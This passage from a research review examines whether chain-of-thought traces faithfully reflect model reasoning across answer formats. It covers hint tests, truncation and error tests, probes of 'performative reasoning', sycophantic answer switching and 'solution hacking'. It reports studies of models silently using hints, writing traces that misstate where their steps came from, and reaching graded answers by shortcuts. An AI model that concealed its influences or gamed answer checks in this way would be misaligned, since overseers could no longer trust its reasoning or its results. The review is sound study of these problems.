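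How often models appear to acknowledge a hint also depends on whether researchers check the trace or the final reply. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched for keywords separately in the traces and in the final replies that users see. In 55.4% of cases, the keywords appeared in the trace but not in the reply, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Some of the keywords, such as "evaluation" and "pattern", are common enough to appear for other reasons.

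The answer format could explain part of that gap. The prompt told models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to explain themselves in the reply. A reply to someone asking for advice usually runs to several paragraphs, which leaves more room to mention an influence, but these data don't show whether models would do so. In *Lie to Me*, Young warns that faithfulness may differ in open-ended writing, in code and in mathematics without a fixed answer format.

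### Hints that are numbers

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) removed the answer options because they regarded options as partial hints. They used 100 problems each from AIME, MATH-500, GSM-Hard (a harder set of grade-school problems) and UniADILR (a logic benchmark). They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, neither of which is a reasoning model, and told both to write out their steps.

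One style of hint attributed the answer to a professor, and the other presented it as restricted data that someone had forgotten to delete. The table shows the results for hints that gave the correct answer outright. "Mentioned" is the share of all properly formatted responses that referred to the hint.

| Problems and model | Correct without hint | Correct with professor hint | Mentioned | Correct with leak hint | Mentioned |
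|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4o | 17.5% | 47.9% | 4.2% | 70.8% | 3.1% |
| AIME, Gemini | 68.5% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 5.7% |
| GSM-Hard, GPT-4o | 67.7% | 74.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 1.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Gemini | 68.0% | 89.4% | 10.6% | 87.1% | 1.1% |
| MATH-500, GPT-4o | 78.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 0.0% |
| MATH-500, Gemini | 92.5% | 96.7% | 2.2% | 100.0% | 2.2% |
| UniADILR, GPT-4o | 34.4% | 54.1% | 17.3% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
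| UniADILR, Gemini | 41.3% | 77.3% | 35.1% | 87.0% | 2.2% |

These shares include problems the model could solve without help, so they are not acknowledgement rates in the sense used above. The AIME results for GPT-4o still allow a rough estimate. The leak hint raised its score by about 53 points, so it probably changed at least 53 of every 100 answers. Only about 3 of every 100 responses mentioned the hint. Even if all of those mentions came from answers the hint had changed, the acknowledgement rate would be at most about 6%.

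This is strong evidence that silent hint use doesn't require answer options. The estimate is less reliable for Gemini because the study excluded responses that were in the wrong format. Only 53 of Gemini's 100 AIME responses to the leak hint remained, compared with 73 without a hint, so the two scores partly cover different problems. For GPT-4o, at least 96 remained in both conditions. The logic results are weaker evidence about free-form answers because a model solves those problems by selecting from a list of statements.

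Marioriyad and colleagues also disguised the answer as a calculation, such as 6 × 8 − 1 for 47. Gemini referred to the hint in 76% to 92% of its responses to mathematics problems, and GPT-4o did so in 7% to 39%. Only Gemini's rates exceeded 80% on GSM-Hard and MATH-500, although the paper describes rates that high as a general result.

Gemini's responses mentioned wrong hints more often than correct ones. On GSM-Hard, 62.9% of responses mentioned the professor when the professor's number was wrong, compared with 10.6% when it was right, probably because the responses discussed the conflict between the wrong number and the model's own result. Young's multiple-choice hints were all wrong, so comparing Young's rates with the table above would exaggerate the effect of removing the options. A fairer comparison would use free-form cases where the model switched to the hinted wrong number, but Marioriyad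 and colleagues report how often wrong hints led to wrong answers, not how often those answers matched the hint.

### When the hint takes some working out

METR removed the answer options to prevent guessing. Its researchers collected 199 hard mathematics problems and rewrote them where necessary so that every answer was a positive whole number. For each model, they kept only the problems it had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one with a clue, they concluded that it had used the clue. Ten failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 10% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. But such a model would rarely succeed on the attempt with the clue unless the clue helped.

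METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. When the clue was simple, the models often didn't acknowledge it in their reasoning traces, as in multiple-choice tests. Other clues took work to use, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. Across 21,272 traces with clues that the models couldn't work out without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the work.

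That result uses a looser definition of faithfulness. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", the trace might contain a statement that the model dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, followed by the step of adding 7 and the answer 23. METR counted this as faithful because it shows the steps, although it misreports where they came from. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, models did so unreliably, even with complex clues.

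METR also had to tell the models firmly to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. A model told to use a clue may mention it more often than one that comes across it by accident.

Both free-form studies suggest that it matters how hard a hint is to use. A model can copy "the answer is C" or "the answer is 47" without writing anything first, but it usually needs to write out a calculation with several steps. Most multiple-choice hints are very easy to use. The low rates at which models acknowledge them may therefore be weak evidence about influences that take more reasoning to act on, whether or not the question has options.

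### Essays, code and advice

Hint tests in which the model writes an essay, a program or advice seem to be rare. In the closest studies, models judge other people's writing. Mariorivad (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of long factual answers and 100 pairs of creative writing. Labels claimed that a text was old or new, or that an expert, another person or a language model had written it. Both models favoured texts labelled as new or as an expert's work, but their explanations almost never mentioned the labels and instead cited the quality of the content.

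*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends this design to labels about an author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. It also concludes that models rely on such cues without acknowledging them.

These results extend hint tests to subjects without an answer key, but not to open answers. The model still chooses between two options, so the researchers can see when it switches its answer, as they can in a multiple-choice test.

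Hint tests would be harder to run on advice than on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a tenant asks whether to sue a landlord and adds that an uncle who is a lawyer thinks they should. The model might recommend sending a letter first and suing if that fails, whether or not the tenant mentions the uncle, but describe the lawsuit more favourably when the tenant does. Researchers would need to decide whether that counts as a changed answer before they could check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the uncle. Code is easier in one respect, because researchers could suggest a particular method and check whether the program uses it.

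### Does a faithful trace have to mention the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests treat incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace is a short summary of a very large computation, so it has to leave things out. They found that other tests, which alter the trace or the model, often rated a trace as faithful even though it didn't mention the hint. For some models, this happened in more than half of cases.

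They also sampled many traces for each question. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k traces with the hinted answer mentions the hint. If n traces give the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, then for one question

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With ten traces, two of which mention the hint, faithful@1 is 20% and faithful@5 is 78%.

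With the professor hint, Gemma-3 4B reached almost 90% at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as evidence that the model's traces were incomplete, not occasionally faithful by luck, but luck would also produce a rise. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its traces would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Their comparison between hints is more informative. When hints were hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, extra samples made little difference for the smaller models, so those models almost never mentioned such hints. Even when extra samples do raise the score, a user normally sees only one trace.

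Their strongest evidence comes from separately measuring how much a hint affects the answer through the reasoning trace and how much it affects the answer directly. To measure the effect through the trace, they took a trace written with the hint, placed it after the question without the hint, and checked how much more likely the hinted answer became. To measure the direct effect, they kept the trace written without the hint and added only the hint. If the hinted option normally has a probability of 10%, and changing only the trace raises it to 45% while adding only the hint raises it to 30%, the effect through the trace is 35 percentage points and the direct effect is 20.

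With the professor hint, the effect through the reasoning trace was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three benchmarks, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. The traces therefore helped determine the answer. With the metadata hint, the direct effect on the answer was generally larger than the effect through the trace, which is consistent with the model choosing an answer first and then justifying it.

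Even when a hint affects the answer through the trace, the trace may not be an honest report. In the counting problem, a trace that adds 33 and 20 without subtracting the overlap would lead any reader towards 53. It would pass this test but still leave out why the model made the mistake. Zaman and Srivastava's results show that a trace can be useful even if it doesn't mention the hint, but a reader still can't learn from such a trace whether the professor influenced the answer.

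METR's results suggest that a trace can reveal a clue's influence without mentioning the clue. A second model, which saw the problem and the trace but not the clue, recognised clue use 99.3% of the time and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the traces written without a clue. However, the clue-free traces came from easier problems, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

The dispute over hint tests has the same limitation as the tests themselves, because Zaman and Srivastava used only questions with fixed options and measured the probability of the hinted option. Their grader for detecting mentions of the hint was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, but their conclusions held when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

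### A hint can act gradually

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked at where in a trace a hint takes effect. They used a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 and found 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the suggested answer. For each question, they picked one trace that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the professor.

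Macar and colleagues then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the reasoning trace it had written with the hint, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on. The suggested answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so it may have had fewer chances to catch the error. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning".

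If hints work this way, asking whether the trace mentions the professor misses most of the hint's effect, which was on the facts the model recalled and whether it went back to check. A model also makes these choices when it writes an essay or gives advice, so there is no obvious reason why gradual bias would occur only with answer options. The researchers did need answer options to measure it, because they tracked the share of completions that ended in one particular letter.

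Macar and colleagues also studied a more realistic task, though still one with a yes-or-no answer, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. They changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. The name affected how often the model brought up certain points, such as whether the applicant was overqualified, and these points affected the decision.

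### What the options change

Models also use hints without acknowledging them when the answer is a number, so the behavior is not a product of multiple choice. But the published rates depend on having a wrong option for the model to switch to, on what the grader counts as an acknowledgement, and often on a correction that uses the number of options. No study described here gave the same model the same questions and equally difficult hints with and without options, so this evidence does not show whether options raise or lower the rate.

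The free-form results also cover only part of what lies outside multiple choice. Their answers are whole numbers, which aren't picked from a list but which a program can still compare with the hint. There is good reason to expect unmentioned influences in essays and advice too, especially given the results on judging texts and résumés, but the acknowledgement rates measured on MMLU can't be applied to essays and advice.

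## When a trace is cut short or altered, does the answer format shape the result?

Hint tests change the question, while other experiments change the trace itself. Researchers cut the trace short and make the model answer immediately (forced answering), or insert an error and see whether the answer changes. They also use probes to predict the answer while the model is still writing. If a model gives the same answer without the trace, or despite an error in it, it probably didn't need the trace to reach that answer.

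Some of these results also hold without answer options. Models tend to copy an answer stated at the end of a trace, whether it is a letter, a number or a phrase. There is much less evidence that models settle on an answer as early without options as with them, because the most detailed measurements come from four-option questions.

### The first truncation tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight tasks, all multiple-choice. These included MMLU, two sets of ARC questions, and AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The traces averaged only four sentences. The researchers cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In another test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and had the model write the rest of the trace from there.

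The results varied widely by task. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on ARC. The model scored 96% on the easier ARC set with or without a trace, so the trace was of little use there. On AQuA, its score rose from 28% to 43% when it reasoned first. All eight tasks gave answer options, so having options can't explain these differences, though it can affect what the tests record.

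One AQuA question states that 30% of a fictional people own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. It asks what share of all the people own at least four, and the correct answer is 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, and the model went on to calculate 6%. That was not among the options (0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%), so the model chose 4.67%.

They present this as an example of a model picking the option closest to its result of 6%, but 7.2% is closer than the option it picked. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change, as if the model had ignored the error. Without options, it would presumably have answered 6%, which the test would have counted as a change.

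On multiple-choice questions, an early answer can also match the final one by chance. If a model guesses blindly among four options until its last step, about a quarter of its early guesses will match its final answer, so it will seem to depend on its trace slightly less than it would in a free-form test.

### A preference for one letter

A model that prefers one letter can also seem to ignore its trace. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, studied a simpler measure that Lanham and colleagues had used to compare models of different sizes: how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. They corrected it for letter preferences by shuffling the options:

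corrected score = share of answers that are the same with and without a trace ÷ share of letters that stay the same after shuffling

The corrected score divides how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace by how often it picks the same letter after the options are reordered. A model that always picks A scores 1.0 ÷ 1.0 = 1. A strong model might give the same answer with and without a trace 90% of the time. If it follows the correct option to its new position, it will pick the same letter only about 25% of the time, for a score of 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6. Before the correction, the model that always picks A seems to ignore its trace more than the strong model does. After the correction, the strong model seems to ignore its trace more.

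Bentham and colleagues found that letter preferences explained much of the apparent unfaithfulness of weaker models. But after correcting for those preferences, they found that the score closely tracked accuracy, with an R² of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), compared with 0.025 before, so they doubt that the corrected score measures faithfulness. The formula probably produces some of that correlation, because an accurate model changes its letter when the correct option moves, which makes the formula's denominator small.

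They also gave Llama 2 models addition problems, which have no answer options. Of the three sizes tested, the 13-billion-parameter model most often changed its answer when it could write a trace. On the multiple-choice tasks, dependence on the trace already fell between 7 and 13 billion parameters. This is weak evidence of a format effect, because the tasks also differed in subject and the researchers compared only three model sizes.

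### When does a model settle on its answer?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for cases where a reasoning model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it were still undecided. They call this performative reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

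- A probe used the model's internal activity up to that point to predict one of four letters.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning there, started the model's reply, and measured how probable the model found each letter.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and predicted a letter, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour one.

A probe that combined activity from many positions in the trace predicted R1's final answer letter on MMLU questions 88% of the time on average, compared with 32% for a simpler probe that used one position at a time. A probe trained on random labels scored 28%, close to chance, which suggests that the first probe decoded R1's answer rather than solving the questions itself.

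Boppana and colleagues measured how far the model's internal knowledge ran ahead of its text by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. They smoothed the accuracy curves, took the difference in slope within each 5% of the trace, and averaged the differences.

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the trace while the monitor's rises from 10% to 90%. The increases are 0.15 and 0.80, so the difference is 0.65. If the probe instead rises steadily from 40% to 95% and the monitor from 30% to 85%, both gain 0.55 and the difference is zero, even though the probe is always 10 points ahead. A score near zero therefore means the two improve at about the same rate, and the text may still omit information that the model contains.

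| Model and benchmark | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder benchmark, the difference almost disappeared for R1 but fell by only about half for GPT-OSS. The conclusion that models reason genuinely on hard questions therefore fits R1 much better than GPT-OSS.

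The researchers trained the probe only on MMLU questions, so it may have missed early answers on GPQA-Diamond, where it predicted R1's answers 68% of the time and GPT-OSS's 51%. But forced answering needs no training and shows the same pattern, so a weak probe is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

On an MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted R1's answer, B, with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed around the point where R1's trace mentioned a difference between two versions of the language.

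In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. R1 changed course less than half as often per step in these traces as in the others, so phrases such as "wait" probably reflect some real uncertainty.

### Why four options matter here

Both benchmarks have four options per question. Boppana and colleagues chose them because the probe could then classify the model's activity as one of four letters instead of decoding a free-form answer. Their comparison therefore shows an effect of difficulty, or of how much a question depends on recall, but does not test the effect of format. The two benchmarks also cover different subjects.

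The answer format probably matters, because a model that can immediately recognise option B as correct might need to reason before it could define "New World Order" unaided. Without the options, a model forced to answer partway through its trace might therefore get the right answer only at a later point.

Without options to review, R1 might also have stated its answer sooner. Much of its apparently unnecessary reasoning on this question reviewed the options, and the monitor was instructed not to treat such a review as a sign of preference. Both changes would narrow the gap between when the model has the answer and when its text reveals it. But for a simple question such as the capital of France, a large model would presumably have the answer at once in either format.

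Boppana and colleagues found that stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. This use of the probe has the same limit, because a probe that predicts one of four answer letters doesn't work on questions without lettered options.

### An answer at the end of the trace

Answer format can affect results even when a benchmark has no answer options. Worked solutions in GSM8K and MATH usually end by stating the answer, and a model that reads such a solution can copy that answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed that this can make a model seem to depend on the last reasoning step when it depends only on the stated answer.

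In the counting problem from earlier, the full trace gives the three counts, calculates 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, and states that the answer is 47. The table compares a model that copies the stated answer with one that recalculates from the three counts in the trace.

| Change to the trace | How the trace ends | Model that copies | Model that recalculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The answer is 47. | 47 | 47 |
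| Error in the last step and the stated answer | 33 + 20 − 6 = 48. The answer is 48. | 48 | 47 |
| The same error, with no stated answer | 33 + 20 − 6 = 48. | Nothing to copy | 47 |
| Correct steps, wrong stated answer | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The answer is 48. | 48 | 47 |
| Seven common multiples instead of six, correct stated answer | 33 + 20 − 7 = 46. The answer is 47. | 47 | 46 |

The copying model's answer moves from 47 to 48 after the first change, but it also answers 48 when the last calculation is correct and only the stated answer is wrong. A researcher who tried only the first change might wrongly conclude that the model relied on that calculation.

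Garcia ran these comparisons on open-weight models. Given complete GSM8K solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of the questions correctly. Errors in the first or middle third of the solution didn't lower its score, but errors in the last third cut it to 21%. When Garcia removed the stated answer from the solutions, errors in the last third lowered the score by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%, and errors in the middle third lowered it by 6.3 points. Removing the stated answer also reduced the effect of late errors from 63 points to 3 for a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH.

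Garcia also kept the steps correct and changed only the stated answer. The study covered ten models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including these:

| Model | Correct, with right stated answer | Correct, with wrong stated answer | Gave the wrong stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
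| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

Larger models generally copied less, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because some of the smaller models were given a more strongly worded wrong ending. With the ordinary wording, the Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters copied the stated wrong answer 59%, 6% and 1% of the time. Qwen3-14B copied it 48% of the time, so size isn't the only factor. Garcia tested nothing as large as the full DeepSeek-R1.

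The reverse change had little effect. When the steps contained errors but the stated answer was right, Qwen 2.5-3B still answered 95% of the questions correctly.

Qwen 2.5-3B still needed the steps to work out an answer itself, though it mostly relied on the stated answer when it read a finished solution. Garcia also had it write its own solutions and forced it to answer after each step. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. Forced answering also worked here without answer options, because the answers were numbers that a program could check.

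Another study without answer options supports the view that small models use the steps. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of GSM8K solutions and had the models finish them. In one solution, they changed 9 × 4 = 36 to 9 × 4 = 15. With errors like this, small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and large models lost much less. The altered solutions in their examples stop before the final answer, so copying a stated answer is unlikely to explain the loss.

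They also found that adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy by only 0% to 6%. However, their example of a padded solution still contains the final answer, so some of the models' apparent resistance to distraction could come from copying it.

### Does this undermine the earlier tests?

Garcia repeated a version of Lanham and colleagues' error test on GSM8K and found that the stated answer determined which part of the trace seemed most important. Garcia left the rest of the solution in place after the inserted error, but Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite it, so the stated answer in their test would normally follow from the altered steps. The criticism therefore applies only partly to the original test.

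The problem is more relevant to their truncation test. In the TV example, the last sentence of the original trace names choice D, so cutting it removes the stated answer but no calculation. If the model's answer then changes, the model may have been relying on the letter rather than the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava used another test from the same study, which replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. This removes both the steps and the stated answer, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

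### Repeating a test without options

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested whether reasoning models take their answers from the trace or from memory, and checked their results in a second format. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a misleading cue to its trace, such as a sentence claiming that a reliable expert suggests B. Separately, they trained the model to memorise wrong answers to the questions. Each method changed some answers.

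They then repeated the experiment on 400 free-form questions with short, checkable answers such as numbers and nouns. The table shows how often each change led the model to the intended wrong answer.

| Model | Cue in the trace | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3% | 32.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 29.2% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 35.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 14.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that these effects closely match the multiple-choice results. Their test of cue placement, which apparently used the multiple-choice questions, allows a rough comparison. When the cue came at the end of the trace, the same four models followed it 66.5%, 69.8%, 44.1% and 25.3% of the time. These rates are 6 to 10 points higher than the rates without answer options, but the models rank in the same order.

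The results for the two formats match less closely when the cue and the memorised answer conflict. On MMLU questions, R1-Qwen-7B followed the cue 76.2% of the time and the memorised answer 5.9% of the time. On free-form questions, it followed the cue 12.1% of the time and the memorised answer 55.2% of the time. The two free-form figures may be in the wrong columns, because the memorised answer worked only 29.2% of the time on its own, and a competing cue is unlikely to make it more effective. If the figures are correct, this model favoured the cue on MMLU and the memorised answer on the free-form questions, though the questions differed in subject as well as format.

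### When the trace is right and the answer is wrong

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, compared a model's trace with its answer under pressure, without editing the trace. After Qwen3-32B had answered a question, they challenged it eight times with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers. The first time the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, they used another run of Qwen3-32B to identify which answer the new trace supported.

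In one case, the model had so far been challenged only with "Are you sure?" In its trace, it reconsidered a question about tonsils and again concluded that the answer was C, which was correct, but it then gave D as its answer.

The researchers also removed the options from one of their multiple-choice sets and asked for short free-form answers.

| Questions | Changed to a wrong answer | Trace still correct at the first change |
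|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| The same set without options | 25.4% | 55.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| GSM8K | 4.3% | 32.0% |

When the options were removed, the model changed its answer about twice as often, but the share of changed answers whose trace was still correct hardly changed. Reporting only one of these measures could make the effect of format look either large or almost absent.

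The higher rate of changed answers may be due to the model drifting more easily without a list of options, as Caldarella and colleagues suggested for abandoned answers. It may also be due to the model giving vague answers that the grader rejects.

The two rates may also come from different questions. If both are shares of initially correct answers, the reported sample sizes and margins of error imply that the model initially gave about 560 correct answers with options but only about 270 without them. Many questions may have been hard to answer without options. Comparing only the questions that the model initially got right in both formats would avoid this problem.

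Li and colleagues argue that explicit reasoning causes the mismatch between trace and answer. With the model's reasoning mode off, its written explanation was still correct when the answer first changed in only 12.8% of cases on the general-knowledge set. They didn't repeat this comparison without answer options, so their evidence for this cause comes only from multiple-choice questions. The GSM8K figure is lower, possibly because the answer is also the last step of the calculation, but it is based on only 25 changed answers and has a margin of error from 17% to 52%.

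They also measured which letter was most probable immediately after the trace. When the trace was right but the answer in the full reply was wrong, the correct letter was the most probable one 84% of the time. Forced answering also requires a letter immediately, so when a user pressures the model, its forced answer can differ from the one it gives when it writes freely.

### Why some results carry over

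Results seem most likely to carry over from one format to the other when the same behaviour is possible in both. A model can copy "B" from the end of a trace as easily as "47", which probably explains why misleading cues worked with and without options. Garcia found the same with short phrases. On 150 common-sense questions, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer stated in the trace 76% of the time.

Results are less likely to carry over to other answer formats when they depend on how many answers the model can choose from. Fixed options limit which answers a model can change to, let answers match by chance, and let a model recognise an answer it couldn't produce. They can therefore affect how often the answer changes and how early in the trace the model seems able to give it, even if the model reasons in the same way.

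All the free-form tests described here used short answers, so none of them shows whether these results hold for essays, where it is harder to say what counts as a changed answer.

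## Does a correct final answer show correct reasoning?

Without answer options, a model can't reach an answer by elimination, but it can still find the right number by searching or guessing. A program that compares only the final number with the answer key gives a lucky guess the same mark as a derivation.

### Reaching an answer without deriving it

Suppose a question asks for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. A model can try small cases: 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. These are the squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the model guesses 50², or 2,500. That is correct, but four cases don't prove that the pattern continues. A proof would also have to show that going from n² to (n + 1)² adds 2n + 1, which is always the next odd number.

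The same method of guessing from small cases fails on another problem. When every pair of a set of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the inside of the circle into regions. For one to five points, the largest possible number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggests 32 for six points, but the correct number is 31. A final-answer test penalises guessing from small cases only when the pattern breaks.

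A model can also find an answer by trying values. For the equation x³ + 2x = 33, it can try 1, 2 and 3 and stop when 3 works. An AIME problem has only a thousand possible answers, so a model could try them all if the conditions are easy to check. A model can also guess the form of an answer, such as an² + bn + c, work out a, b and c from three small cases, and check the result on a fourth.

### Solution hacking

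Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call such behaviour solution hacking. They consider a solution hacked if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning the question was meant to test with a shortcut that doesn't independently establish the answer. Using a different method from the reference solution doesn't by itself count as hacking.

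One of their examples asks for the longest round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model stated a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. It gave no argument that a longer trip was impossible. In a chemistry example, a model had to identify a thallium salt from the share of metal in its mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the share matched, but did not calculate the share for other candidate salts.

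Ren and colleagues tested 11 models on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems at three levels of difficulty. The easy problems came from textbooks and the lower levels of MATH, the medium ones from olympiads and similar collections, and the hard ones from Humanity's Last Exam. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) judged each solution by majority vote, without seeing the answer key. No model judged its own work, so when one of the three had written the solution, the other two had to agree before it counted as hacked.

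The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% to medium ones and 37.4% to hard ones. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, even though only solutions with correct answers meet the definition. The rates also rise partly because only top models received the easy problems. For the strongest version in each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

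The study reports the share of correct answers affected for each model, on the medium and hard problems combined:

| Model | Correct | Share of correct answers judged hacked | Correct and not hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
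| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Leaving out hacked answers moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third. Gemini's low rate of flagged solutions may come partly from the voting rule, since both of its two judges had to flag a solution, compared with two out of three for models outside the panel, such as Kimi-K3.

The type of answer seems to matter as well as the difficulty of the question. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number or a named compound is easier to search for than a formula, though they haven't tested this directly.

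### How reliable are these rates?

To check the panel, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, compared with the roughly 65% agreement that calling every solution clean would have produced. It missed 39% of the solutions the experts called hacked and flagged as hacked 17% of those they called clean.

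Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it falsely reported, but whether the panel undercounts depends on how common hacks are. With those error rates, it would overcount if fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacked, because it would wrongly flag more clean solutions than it would miss hacked ones. The 300 solutions also included more suspicious cases than a random sample would, so the error rates may not apply to the full set. A separate calculation with an earlier judge, which allowed for this sampling, is better evidence that the rates are lower bounds. It raised the estimate for the three strongest models from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, and by more in chemistry.

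Checking each step for errors does not reliably separate clean solutions from hacked ones. Ren and colleagues' checker found errors in 53% of the clean solutions, because an honest derivation can contain a small slip. It found none in 15% of the hacked solutions, because a model can carry out a numerical search perfectly without doing the analysis that the question was meant to test.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

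Ren and colleagues then gave the three panel models instructions that discouraged shortcuts and allowed them to say they couldn't solve the problem rigorously. One version listed forbidden shortcuts, and another required proof that the answer was the only possible one. A third explained the grading rule but allowed exhaustive searches where appropriate. The strictest required the model to commit to a method first and label each key step as derived or guessed.

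| Instruction | Correct | Solutions judged hacked | Correct and not hacked | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Proof that the answer is unique | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Grading rule explained | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Method chosen first | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

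If the models could have derived the answers they had guessed, forbidding shortcuts should have raised the share of answers that were correct and used no shortcuts. That share barely changed under three of the instructions, so Ren and colleagues conclude that the lost points mostly came from shortcuts. The strictest instruction lowered the score by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 came from answers that used shortcuts and 3.4 from answers that didn't, so it also suppressed legitimate work.

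Results differed by subject. In physics, the strictest instruction cut the share of correct answers without hacks from 26.7% to 20.9%, while in chemistry the list of forbidden shortcuts raised it from 31.1% to 37.2%. In mathematics, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3% according to the study's introduction, but only from 52.8% to 44.0% according to its detailed results.

A model could also respond to these instructions by guessing as before and then writing a more convincing derivation. The panel judged only the written solution, so some of the drop in hacking could reflect guesses that the panel failed to detect. The option to decline was meant to discourage this, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

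### When is a search a legitimate method?

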